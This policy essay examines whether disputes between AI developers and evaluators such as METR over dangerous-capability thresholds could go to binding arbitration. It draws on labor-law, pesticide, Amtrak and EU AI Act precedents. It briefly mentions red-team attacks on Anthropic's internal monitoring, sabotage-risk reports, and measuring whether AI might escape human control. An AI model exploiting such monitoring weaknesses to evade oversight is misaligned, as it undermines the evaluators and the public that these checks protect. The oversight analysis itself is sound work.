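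In September, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not, because METR was not independent, had too few staff and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff had "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a research center that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Seven weeks after this critique, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold for automated research, which is some evidence that these ties had not kept it from speaking out. But Gyges was right that Anthropic could revoke METR's authority. Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to resident bank examiners, but a bank can't remove its examiners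 when it dislikes their questions.

Anthropic aims to propose by December 15 how governments could fund embedded evaluators, secure their access and keep them independent, according to EconoTimes. A statute could go further and pay evaluators and arbitrators from a levy on all frontier developers, so that no single company could cut off the money.

### What an arbitrator would need beyond that

An arbitrator would need legal power to demand documents, question employees under oath and have the disputed model tested. METR conducted about 15 interviews for its November assessment, but it could not compel anyone to answer.

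Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer of Hugging Face, said at a conference in October that reproducing a test may require access to a model's weights, according to EconoTimes. She added that a better harness, the software that surrounds a model and lets it act, could allow a weaker model to outperform a stronger one. An arbitrator who ordered a test would therefore have to specify the harness as well as the model, and would need either technical training or an adviser with no stake in the result.

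Some of the evidence may belong to competitors. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When it included models from all developers, it got 1.4 times, as Bot Mutiny reports. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. An arbitrator could not easily choose between these explanations from Anthropic's files alone, because rivals hold the best evidence about how they tune their own models. They would want a guarantee that Anthropic would never see it.

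METR has already handled several companies' secrets at once. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and to private information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public one that used only the non-public information the companies approved for disclosure. An arbitrator could keep competitors' information separate in the same way, but would need the power to publish without the companies' approval.

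Anyone who collects such files becomes a target for thieves. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Instead of keeping copies, an arbitrator could reduce the risk of theft by reading the most sensitive material on the developer's premises and equipment, as METR's embedded team can.

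### Publishing a ruling based on secret evidence

A secret award could bind both sides, but other developers and evaluators would learn nothing from it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before there is anything standard to verify. Companies don't make uniform safety claims that an outsider could check, and there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She argues that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on judgments they can't inspect. An arbitrator's judgment would be equally hard to inspect if the award gave no reasons, and later arbitrators would have only the first awards to guide them.

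An earlier review offers a partial solution, in which someone outside the company checks the reasons for redactions, although readers still can't see the missing passages. In October 2025, METR (2025) saw non-public evidence behind an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. It concluded that, on balance, the company's stated reasons justified the redactions, and that the public version marked them accurately.

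An arbitrator could do this checking and make the final decision about what to remove. The full award would go to the two sides and to any court that reviewed it. The public version would give the ruling, the reasoning, the probability that the model had crossed the threshold, and the cutoff. It would also list the withheld evidence and state whether each item raised or lowered the probability. If the arbitrator put the probability at 39 percent, for example, the public version could add that the published evidence alone supported about 25 percent and that confidential training records had raised the figure. Readers could then check part of the ruling and would know how much of it they had to take on trust.

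Anthropic says it keeps some safety information private because it could help malicious actors, and some because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. An arbitrator could withhold instructions for misuse indefinitely but release commercial details after a year or so, when a competitor would gain little from them. Some information fits both descriptions, such as the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's November assessment because it could speed up other developers.

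### How long would a case take?

Arbitration deadlines in labor law are fairly short, but the full wait for an award can be much longer. Pennsylvania's statute gives a panel 30 days from the appointment of its neutral chair. New Jersey gave an arbitrator 45 days in its 2010 revision and raised that to 90 in 2014. The bill now pending would allow 150. In New York, police waited an average of 790 days in 2001 to 2006 between the end of one contract and the award that set the next. That figure includes bargaining and mediation, while New Jersey's deadline runs only from the arbitrator's assignment, but an evaluator worried about a dangerous model would care about the whole wait.

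METR's assessment of Anthropic took 85 days from its start to publication, almost exactly New Jersey's limit, even though METR had reviewed Anthropic's reports before and had no opposing case to hear or binding decision to write. The work took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, or roughly 140 person-days. New Jersey's fee cap covers only ten days of an arbitrator's work. At the same $1,000 a day, 140 days would cost $140,000, and each side would pay half. A developer could easily afford its $70,000, and METR could afford the same, but a smaller evaluator might drop a good case to avoid the bill.

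Narrower questions take less time. In the spring, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new weaknesses. In October, METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, which took two people three weeks. An arbitrator who only had to decide whether a model could break into a certain kind of network might finish in a month, but whether AI has doubled the pace of a company's research is a much broader question.

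Companies release models faster than most of these procedures could produce an award. METR published a summary of its pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra ten weeks later, on September 3. At that rate, a 90-day case about one model would end after its successor had come out, and a 790-day wait would span about eleven releases. If a company's rate of progress has in fact doubled, it now makes as much progress in 90 days as it used to make in six months.

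Embedded evaluators could shorten a case by preparing the record before any dispute begins. If they and the developer had already agreed on the data and listed their disagreements, an arbitrator might need only three or four weeks. The developer would have to give them access to a new model early enough to do this. METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's February risk report on May 8, more than two months later, which would be too late to affect most release decisions.

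The award could also cover later models. METR designed its *Frontier Risk Report* to assess whole companies at regular intervals rather than single models at release. In the same way, a finding that a model has crossed a threshold could apply to the company's more capable models until the developer shows that one of them is an exception, while a finding that it hasn't should lapse when a stronger model arrives.

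### What happens to the model in the meantime?

During arbitration, labor law usually keeps the existing terms in force. In New Jersey and Michigan, neither side may change pay, hours or working conditions while a case is pending unless the other consents. Consenting doesn't weaken a side's position in the case. A town can't cut officers' pay to pressure their union, and the officers keep working under the old terms.

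The standstill is tolerable in police disputes because both sides once accepted the old terms and an award can be retroactive. If an officer earning $80,000 waits 790 days for a 3.2 percent raise, the town can make up the difference with about $5,500 in back pay. A developer can't retroactively protect a model that has been stolen or misused.

A new model has no earlier contract whose terms could stay in force during arbitration. A developer can use a model internally long before the public hears of it, so most of the company's staff may depend on it by the time an evaluator objects. If "existing terms" meant the model's use on the day of the petition, a developer could protect itself by giving the model to everyone at the company before the evaluator had finished testing. If the phrase meant the situation before the model existed, the whole company could lose a tool it was using because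 of one petition. A statute would have to define the standstill and require developers to notify evaluators before a new model goes into wide internal use.

Suppose a case takes 13 weeks and concerns a model that the company uses internally but has not released. The law could choose among these rules:

| Rule during the case | Cost to the developer | Cost to the evaluator and the public |
|---|---|---|
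| Full use, including release | Little or none | Up to 13 weeks of possible danger, and a ruling that may come too late |
| Internal use with extra monitoring, no release | Monitoring, and a release up to 13 weeks late | Some remaining danger inside the company |
| No use except for tests | The same delay, and a return to the previous model | Little danger from the model, but less evidence of how it behaves in real work |

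Extra monitoring looks manageable. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing power used by the activity it covered. At that rate, 13 weeks of monitoring would use as much computing power as 2.6 weeks of the activity. Delaying a release for 13 weeks would be a greater burden, because that is longer than the time between OpenAI's summer and September models.

How much a ban on internal use would harm a company depends on how much better the new model is than the one it replaced. Anthropic's Model 2 was about a month ahead of its predecessor on the company's general index, but far ahead on a test of how well it could substitute for researchers. A company that had to return to the older model would probably lose most in AI research, which one of the disputed thresholds covers. Monitoring also gives the least protection there, because staff could use the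 disputed model under perfect supervision for 13 weeks and still build its successor with it. A standstill over automated research should therefore at least limit the model's use in AI research.

Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that each week of full use without interim safeguards does four units of harm if the model has crossed the threshold, and each week of unnecessary safeguards does one. If the chance of a crossing is 39 percent, the expected harm over 13 weeks is about 20 units without safeguards and 8 with them. Over three weeks, the figures are about 4.7 and 1.8. Safeguards are the better choice in both cases, so a quick ruling reduces the harm from a bad interim rule but doesn't remove the need for a good one.

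But at the start of a case, nobody has a careful estimate like 39 percent. The arbitrator could spend the first week deciding whether the petition is strong enough to justify a standstill, much as a court does when someone asks for a temporary order. After that, the law could make delay count against whichever side asks for more time. The safeguards would stay in place if the developer asked, and lapse until the ruling if the evaluator did. An evaluator would then have to prepare its case before filing, and a developer that believed its model was safe would have a reason to hand over the evidence quickly. The labor rule about consent would also help, because a developer could accept monitoring on the first day without admitting that its model had crossed the threshold.

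## Could US law make such arbitration compulsory and binding?

Congress could probably force an AI developer into binding arbitration, but it would have trouble using the kind of arbitrator that cities and police unions use, a private person chosen for one case whose award no official can change. Federal courts have accepted compulsory arbitration several times. They have objected mostly to private or unsupervised people using the government's power over companies that never agreed to it.

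### Compulsory arbitration in federal labor law

The Supreme Court once objected to the compulsion itself. Kansas had created a Court of Industrial Relations to fix pay and hours in food, fuel, clothing and transport, and that court ordered a small meatpacker to raise wages. In *Wolff Packing v. Court of Industrial Relations* (1923), the justices unanimously rejected the order. Chief Justice Taft wrote that it took away the company's freedom of contract, and that meatpacking did not affect the public enough to justify this. Courts abandoned this reasoning in the 1930s, when the Supreme Court upheld price controls on milk and a minimum wage for women. They now ask only whether an economic regulation has a rational basis, which a law on dangerous AI models would easily have.

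Congress imposed arbitration on the railroads in 1963. The companies wanted to remove firemen from diesel freight locomotives, which had no coal to shovel, and the unions were close to a national strike. The law sent that question, and another about crew sizes, to a seven-member board with two members from each side and three neutrals. If the two sides couldn't agree on the neutrals, the president could name them. The award bound both sides for up to two years. The unions sued, and federal courts in Washington upheld the law in 1964.

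The Postal Service has had permanent compulsory arbitration of labor disputes since 1970, when Congress reorganized it after an illegal strike. Each side names one member of a three-person board, and those two choose the third. A federal mediation agency fills any seat left empty. But the Postal Service is part of the government, so Congress was not binding a private company.

Most private employers have never faced anything like compulsory arbitration. In *H.K. Porter v. NLRB* (1970), a company had bargained for years without agreeing to deduct union dues from its workers' pay. The labor board thought the company was stalling in bad faith and ordered it to agree to the deductions. The Supreme Court overturned the order because the labor statute let the board require a company to negotiate but not to agree. That limit came from the statute, not the Constitution, and Justice Black wrote that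 any change was up to Congress.

The Faster Labor Contracts Act, which a bipartisan group of senators introduced in March 2025, would make that change for a new union's first contract. As introduced, it would give the two sides 90 days to bargain and 30 days of mediation before sending them to an arbitration panel, whose award would bind them for two years. If Congress passed it, the resulting lawsuits would test compulsory arbitration for ordinary private companies much more directly than any police case has.

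States have less room than Congress to compel arbitration. Wisconsin once required public utilities and their unions to settle disputes by arbitration instead of strikes, but in 1951 the Supreme Court struck the law down because it conflicted with the federal right to strike. This is a large part of why state arbitration laws cover mainly public employees, whom the federal labor statute leaves to the states. Until 1974 that statute also excluded nonprofit hospitals. New York imposed arbitration on them, and its highest court upheld the law in 1970. This is a rare example of a state making private employers accept an arbitrator's terms, and it was possible only because the federal statute did not yet cover those hospitals.

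### Why arbitration over pesticide data survived

Pesticide regulation offers a closer precedent than any labor case. A company that wants to sell a pesticide must register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit safety studies. Under a 1978 law, a competitor registering a similar product may rely on those studies if it offers to pay for them. If the two companies can't agree on a price within 90 days, either can start binding arbitration.

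Suppose the studies cost $4 million, the first company asks for $2 million and the competitor offers $800,000. The arbitrator decides how much the competitor must pay, and a court can overturn that decision only for fraud, misrepresentation or other misconduct. A competitor that refuses to take part or to pay can lose its registration. A first company that refuses to take part loses its claim to payment.

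In *Thomas v. Union Carbide* (1985), the Supreme Court rejected several large pesticide makers' argument that Article III of the Constitution entitled them to a federal judge with protected tenure and salary. Justice O'Connor reasoned that the right to payment for the data existed only because Congress had created it as part of a public regulatory program, so Congress could also choose a quick way to settle its value. She added that competitors had consented to arbitration by using the data, and that the limited court review was enough to catch an arbitrator who deliberately ignored the law.

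An AI statute could rely on much of this. A duty to add safeguards when a model crosses a statutory threshold would also exist only because Congress had created it, as part of a program to protect the public. But the pesticide arbitrators only decide how to divide a bill, while the EPA decides whether the product is safe enough to sell. Deciding whether a model has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold looks more like the EPA's job than the arbitrators'. A direct copy of the pesticide law would let an arbitrator decide what a developer owes for an evaluator's tests, which is a smaller and much easier question.

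The Supreme Court has also become more protective of the right to a judge since 1985. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), it held that when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks civil penalties for fraud, the accused can demand a jury trial. An arbitrator in AI disputes should therefore probably decide only whether the safeguards apply, and leave fines to a court.

### Why Amtrak's arbitrator did not

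*Union Carbide* settled only the Article III question. The litigation over Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, dealt with who may make rules for private companies and who must appoint an arbitrator.

Amtrak runs mostly on tracks owned by freight railroads, whose trains often delay its own. A 2008 law told Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration to write performance standards together, including standards for punctuality. If they had not finished within 180 days, any party could ask another agency, the Surface Transportation Board, to appoint an arbitrator whose decision would be binding. Failure to meet the standards could lead to an investigation of a freight railroad and an order to pay damages.

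Amtrak and the FRA agreed on standards in 2010 without an arbitrator. The freight railroads' trade association sued anyway, in *Association of American Railroads v. Department of Transportation*.

| Year | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | D.C. Circuit | Amtrak is a private company, so Congress can't give it a share in regulating other companies |
| 2015 | Supreme Court | Amtrak counts as part of the government here, so the appeals court must think again |
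| 2016 | D.C. Circuit | Amtrak has a financial interest in the standards, and the law provides for the arbitrator's appointment in the wrong way |
| 2018 | D.C. Circuit | Removing the arbitration clause is enough, and the rest of the law can stand |

The 2016 ruling found the arbitrator's appointment unconstitutional. The president must nominate, and the Senate must confirm, every "principal officer", roughly an official who uses significant federal power without a superior who can correct the result. Nobody in the government could change the arbitrator's decision, so the arbitrator was a principal officer, whom the Surface Transportation Board had no right to appoint. The court also held that Amtrak's role denied the freight railroads due process, because Amtrak had a financial interest and was helping to regulate companies it competes with for track.

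Removing the arbitration clause in 2018 solved both problems. Without an arbitrator, Amtrak couldn't impose standards if the FRA refused to agree. The FRA's power to refuse kept the government in control, though it also allowed the deadlock Congress had wanted to eliminate.

The 2008 law didn't require the arbitrator to be a public official. Justice Alito wrote in a separate opinion in 2015 that allowing a private arbitrator would be unconstitutional by itself, since it would let a private person regulate companies without their consent.

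### Who would have to appoint an AI arbitrator?

Amtrak's arbitrator would have written general standards, while an AI arbitrator would only decide whether one model had crossed a threshold already set by statute. This difference is a good answer to the complaint about private rulemaking, provided the threshold is clearer than "meaningful help".

The Constitution's rules on appointing officers could prevent an arbitrator from making a final decision for the government. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that officials who decide patent disputes could not make such decisions because the president had not nominated them and the Senate had not confirmed them. The Court let them keep deciding cases but gave the director of the Patent Office, who is confirmed by the Senate, the power to review their decisions. An arbitrator hired for a single case is arguably not an officer,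 since an officer normally holds a continuing position. But the D.C. Circuit treated Amtrak's arbitrator, who would also have had a single task, as a principal officer.

Congress could therefore create a permanent panel of AI arbitrators whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. Arbitrators could still be drawn from it at random, and each side could still strike a name. But confirmation is slow and leaves seats empty, and few specialists would go through it to hear a handful of cases a year.

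Or the secretary of commerce could appoint the panel and have the power to review its awards. This would be quicker to set up and would comply with *Arthrex*. The award would then bind the developer and the evaluator but not the secretary, who might reverse a finding of "crossed" to help an American company stay ahead of its rivals, or a finding of "not crossed" after alarming news. Police unions and cities accept arbitrators largely because politicians can't overturn their awards in this way.

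Private specialists could still do most of the work of resolving a dispute if an official made the final decision. The Supreme Court accepted such an arrangement in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which concerned a federal fund for telephone and internet service. A private company helps run the fund by calculating figures and giving advice, but the Federal Communications Commission makes the final decisions.

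If a law treated a model as over the threshold as soon as an evaluator objected, a private organization could restrict a company just by objecting. The Supreme Court rejected something similar in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), where a law let the larger coal producers and the miners set wages and hours for everyone else. An evaluator usually doesn't compete with the developer, which makes the problem less serious, but one that depended on a rival developer for its income would have a conflict of interest like Amtrak's. A public official should therefore decide whether an evaluator's objection is strong enough to justify safeguards during the case.

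### What state courts made of unelected arbitrators

State courts heard challenges to the use of private arbitrators decades earlier, usually because a city objected that an unelected person was deciding how to spend its money. Berkowitz, in *Arbitration of Public-Sector Interest Disputes*, lists four such challenges in 1975 alone. Courts upheld the public-sector arbitration laws in New York, Michigan and Washington but struck down South Dakota's. Craver (1980), in *The Judicial Enforcement of Public Sector Interest Arbitration*, found that the highest courts of Colorado and Utah had also struck down such laws, but that a large majority of the state supreme courts that considered the question had upheld them. The Utah court complained that arbitrators were "private citizens with no responsibility to the public".

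The courts on the other side mostly reasoned that the legislature had already made the law by setting a policy and some criteria, so the arbitrator only had to find the facts and apply the criteria to them. Rhode Island's court went further and called the arbitrators public officials, which Craver dismisses as a verbal trick. Nebraska avoided the question by giving the disputes to a state agency.

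Michigan's judges divided equally on arbitration panels appointed by the head of the state labor commission, which was enough to save those panels, but a majority rejected panels that the parties had picked themselves. The difference was that the governor appointed the head of the commission, so voters could in theory hold someone responsible. Craver thinks this reasoning is naive, because no governor will lose an election over an arbitrator's award. He may be right about elections, but federal judges later asked for much the same chain of appointment in the Amtrak case.

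These cases are only a partial guide to AI. The Utah court was troubled that voters' representatives were losing control of a budget, an objection that is weaker for a developer, which has no voters. But a company has due process rights of its own, whereas a city is created by its state, which can generally tell it what to do. When New York's highest court upheld arbitration for private hospitals, it required the arbitrator's award to have a basis "in law and the record before him", not just in his good faith.

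Criteria in the statute reassure judges, though they may not change the awards much. Craver reports that awards in Michigan, where the law lists detailed factors, looked no different from awards in Pennsylvania, where it lists none. Experienced arbitrators considered the same factors anyway. Berkowitz, an economist and arbitrator, calls comparison with other workers' pay "a fairly empty box", since any competent advocate can find a comparison that helps their side. A reference to "public safety" in an AI law could likewise satisfy a court without limiting the arbitrator much, which is another reason to put the probability cutoff in the statute.

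### How closely would a court check the award?

When parties have agreed to rights arbitration, American courts barely review the award. Craver argues for somewhat stricter review when a law imposes arbitration, because one side may never have wanted it and the arbitrator has more freedom. The standards he describes are still lenient. Rhode Island's court looked for "any competent evidence" in support of an award, and New York's for a "plausible basis". Michigan's statute sets a stricter test, requiring substantial evidence on the whole record.

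Suppose an AI panel finds a 39 percent chance that a developer has doubled its pace of progress, and the law requires safeguards above 20 percent. The developer appeals, arguing that the chance is 15 percent. A judge using Michigan's standard would ask whether a reasonable panel could have reached its finding from the evidence, rather than redo the estimate. The evidence on Anthropic's pace would have supported many different rulings. An appeal would be more likely to catch an arbitrator who used the wrong cutoff or refused to hear a witness than one who misjudged the model.

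Appeals would also let the parties stall. According to Craver, arbitration is usually on hold while a court considers whether it should happen. California's supreme court dealt with this in a firefighters' case, where the city argued that staffing levels were not a proper subject for arbitration. The court sent the question to the arbitrators to establish the facts, and left any complaint about their powers until afterward. An AI law should do the same, because otherwise a developer could litigate whether the threshold covers a model for as long as the model is in use.

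If a statute requires an award by a certain date, a court may refuse to enforce a late one. A developer that expected to lose would then have an incentive to delay handing over its data. The statute should provide that a late award is still valid.

Courts in Wisconsin and Washington refused to cancel awards just because the arbitrator had been in contact with one side. The objecting party had to prove that the contact influenced the result. That would be hard to prove in a field where arbitrators, evaluators and developers' staff often know one another, and a rule requiring arbitrators to disclose their ties beforehand would work better.

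### What the bills of 2026 would do

None of the main federal proposals appears to use arbitration to settle disputes over thresholds. An official or a judge would decide, using evidence from outside experts. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department. Anthropic has circulated a draft of its own, which leaked in October.

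| Proposal | Who examines the model or company | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | The government |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | The government, whose approval a model needs before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | The secretary of commerce |
| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators that certify themselves | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |

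The original version of the FRONTIER Act, which went to two House committees on July 23 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), has the clearest route of appeal. It would let the government issue an emergency order against a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the sponsors, the developer could then ask for a fast administrative hearing, at which the secretary in charge would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to the federal district court in Washington and then to the D.C. Circuit. Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

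The parties could still dispute much at the hearing, because the bill's text (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk" without saying how near or how probable the catastrophe must be. A specialist panel would fit most naturally at this stage. It could hear the evidence and make a finding within a fixed time, and the secretary could review that finding, as *Arthrex* seems to require. Trahan has since revised the bill, which Hashim and colleagues call the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

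Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The Act would require approval before a model is released, so a deadlock would keep the model off the market, whereas today the developer can release it anyway. An arbitrator would then be useful mainly to the developer, as protection against an agency that never reaches a decision.

The SAFE AI Act would affect the dispute between Anthropic and METR most directly. It would let the government's AI testing center limit how fast a company's capabilities may grow, so a disagreement over whether progress had doubled could become one over whether the company had broken the law. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises "due process" but describes no appeal.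 A separate bill from Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026).

If a statute doesn't set out its own appeal process, a company can generally challenge a final agency decision in federal court under the Administrative Procedure Act. The judge normally defers to the agency on the facts, but since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide for themselves what a statute means. If Congress wrote "twice the previous rate of progress" into law, a judge would decide which rate that meant, but would usually defer to the agency on whether the rate had doubled.

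Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, according to Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026). The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent threat of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

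A federal judge is independent and already has a valid appointment, so the draft avoids the problem that ruled out Amtrak's arbitrator. But judges are rarely specialists in AI, and the draft favors the developer by directing the court to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, the users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that it doesn't direct the court to consider the harm of letting the model go ahead. If a judge counted only the harm from a false alarm, only certainty would justify an order. Most judges would presumably consider the catastrophe anyway, since the government has to prove the threat of one. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei, replying to Calvin, agreed that the company could have handled the draft better.

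The draft and the original FRONTIER Act would also override many state laws on frontier AI, while the three newer bills would leave stronger state laws in place. The federal rule on appointing officers doesn't apply to state officials, so a state could let its agency appoint AI arbitrators and make their awards final, subject to the state's constitution. Congress could still override such a law, as it did Wisconsin's utilities law.

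### A legal duty or a condition that a developer accepts

Consent would remove many of the constitutional difficulties. If METR and Anthropic wrote an arbitration clause into their next agreement, the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 would generally make it enforceable, and a court could overturn the award only on narrow grounds such as fraud, evident bias or an arbitrator exceeding the agreed powers. They could choose any specialist as arbitrator without Senate confirmation. The clause should ask the arbitrator to apply an existing standard, because Craver notes that courts have traditionally hesitated to enforce private agreements to arbitrate the terms of a new contract.

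But a contract binds only the companies that sign it, and a developer that expected to lose could let it expire. A statutory duty would cover every developer until Congress repealed it.

A license condition falls between the two. The government could let developers release a frontier model only if they agree to arbitrate disputes about it. Washington already had what Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls a de facto licensing system for AI models. As of October, the administration had not published its framework, and outsiders didn't know which models it covered. Arbitration under an unpublished framework would give either side little protection, since an arbitrator couldn't hold the government to terms that nobody else had seen.

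Whether accepting such a condition counts as real consent depends partly on what the government offers in return. The Supreme Court treated pesticide companies as having made a voluntary exchange, but in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) it refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit for which growers had to give something up. It observed that raisins, unlike dangerous pesticides, are "a healthy snack". A frontier model that can help someone make a biological weapon is presumably closer to a pesticide, but a developer whose model had never approached a threshold could argue that its product is more like raisins.

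A federal agency probably couldn't require AI developers to arbitrate their disputes with it unless Congress changed the law. The Administrative Dispute Resolution Act lets agencies use binding arbitration when all parties consent, but forbids them to require that consent as a condition of a contract or benefit, so Congress would have to make an exception.

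## Would another procedure do better?

Under federal law, an official would probably need the power to overrule an arbitrator in disputes over AI thresholds, so the award would lose some of the finality that police unions and cities value in arbitration. A milder or narrower procedure might then settle these disputes just as well, and sooner.

### Findings that nobody has to accept

Either side may ignore a fact-finder's published recommendation, so fact-finding works only if doing so is embarrassing. *Arbitration as a Strike Substitute in Labour Negotiations* (Miron, 1980) describes a 1938 law in the Canadian province of Alberta that made recommendations harder to ignore. A board with a member from each side held a full hearing and wrote a non-binding award. The union and the employer then had to vote formally on it before any strike or lockout.

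Fact-finding seems to do less harm to bargaining than arbitration. Feuille's *Compulsory Arbitration and Police Labor Relations* cites research on New York's police negotiations, in which the two sides stayed further apart under conventional arbitration than they had under fact-finding. It also cites a comparison of firefighters in different states. Negotiations ended in an award much more often where arbitration was available than they ended in a fact-finder's report elsewhere. But if either side rejects the report, the dispute remains unsettled, and New York's teachers, who had fact-finding but no arbitration, kept striking.

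METR's November assessment already worked a little like a fact-finder's report, since it may have hastened Anthropic's announcement that it had met the threshold. But METR was a party to the dispute, and Anthropic controlled the redactions. A law could instead have an agency appoint a neutral fact-finder with the power to demand documents and final authority over redactions. It could also copy Alberta's vote by requiring the company's directors to accept or reject the findings, and publish their reasons, before releasing the model. Because the findings would not be binding, Congress would avoid most of the constitutional problems over who appoints the fact-finder.

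### Why America never got a science court

In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a more ambitious kind of fact-finding, which journalists later named the science court. *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010) traces its history. Kantrowitz distrusted committees of scientific advisers because their members had often already made up their minds and were accountable to nobody. He wanted to separate the scientific part of a public decision from the political part, keep judges separate from advocates, and publish the results. An article from the Cato Institute gives the example of a nuclear plant, for which experts would estimate the risk to people nearby, the output and the running costs, but would not say whether to build it.

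Kantrowitz later added cross-examination, and in 1976 he chaired a White House task force that worked out the details. The court would choose an advocate for each side from groups that applied. Its opinion would list the statements nobody contested, its findings on the contested ones, and the questions it couldn't answer from the evidence. More than 250 people attended a public meeting on the plan that September, and both presidential candidates endorsed the principle.

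The critics had some good arguments. The physicist Barry Casper said that facts and values are hard to separate, because choosing which question to put to the court is already a political act. Others doubted that anyone expert enough to judge could still have an open mind, or feared that an official verdict would silence dissent.

But the science court failed mainly because nobody with power had to use it. In 1977 Minnesota's governor suggested trying it on a bitter dispute over a high-voltage power line. A mediator negotiated with the utilities and the line's opponents, but by the spring of 1978 they had not agreed to take part. Supporters of the court said the fight had gone too far by then. The Carter administration also let the idea drop. Kantrowitz concluded that Washington did not want an institution that might be hard to control.

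He did claim two smaller successes. The threat of a science court brought the parties together over routine breast X-rays for women under 50, and professional societies changed their advice. A federal energy agency also used the procedure to compare fusion reactor designs. The agency was asking a technical question for its own use, which is fairly close to a threshold case. Casper's objection would also be somewhat weaker if a legislature had already chosen the question and decided how much doubt to tolerate. But a developer would still have no more reason to volunteer than the two sides in Minnesota had.

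### Asking a specialist one narrow question

Companies that buy other companies routinely use expert determination, in which a specialist gives a binding answer to a technical question. The buyer pays an estimated price on the day of the sale. A few months later, it sends the seller a final count of the business's working capital, which is roughly its cash, inventory and unpaid customer bills minus what it owes suppliers. If the two sides can't agree, an independent accounting firm decides the disputed items, often within about 30 days and from written submissions alone.

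Suppose the price was based on $5 million of working capital. The buyer counts only $4.2 million, because it thinks customers will never pay $800,000 of their bills, and asks for $800,000 back. The accountant thinks customers will pay $500,000 of those bills, so the buyer gets $300,000. Many contracts divide the accountant's fee according to how much of its claim each side lost. The buyer lost $500,000 of its $800,000 claim, so it pays 62.5 percent of the fee. If it had claimed only $400,000, it would have received the same $300,000 and paid 25 percent. The accountant usually can't go outside the two sides' figures, which gives each side a reason to exaggerate, and the fee rule helps offset that.

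Companies keep most of these determinations private, so what is known about them comes mainly from lawsuits over what the accountant may decide. In *Chicago Bridge & Iron v. Westinghouse* (2017), the seller of a company that built nuclear plants thought the buyer owed it about $428 million. The buyer thought the seller owed it more than $2 billion, mostly because it considered the company's long-standing accounting methods improper, and it wanted the accountant to rule on those methods. Delaware's highest court refused to allow this, because the accountant's only job under the contract was to check that the final count followed the company's past methods.

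Parties to a threshold dispute would also try to present questions of interpretation as technical ones. A specialist can determine whether a test program scored a run correctly or whether the model had enough computing time. But an evaluator who wants a stricter reading of "meaningful help", or a developer who wants a looser one, could frame the disagreement as a question about scoring. The order appointing the specialist would therefore have to state the question exactly. METR and Anthropic, for example, could have agreed on a question about their baseline, but a specialist could not have settled whether the public report was candid enough.

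### A regulator that hears the company first

The European Union gives the decision to a regulator. Under its AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have extra duties, such as assessing and reducing risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft. The law presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). This test is much broader than a threshold for helping with a biological weapon.

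Under the procedure on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. The company may argue in the notification that its model is an exception, but it has to prove this. If it fails, the model counts as posing a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, and the company can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The article sets no deadline for the Commission's decision.

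An outside evaluator such as METR has no formal part in this procedure. The nearest equivalent is a panel of 60 independent scientists, which can send the European Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* requires a majority of the panel to support an alert, or 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. The AI Office must then consider the alert, and has two weeks to act on a complete one or close it, but it doesn't have to agree with the panel.

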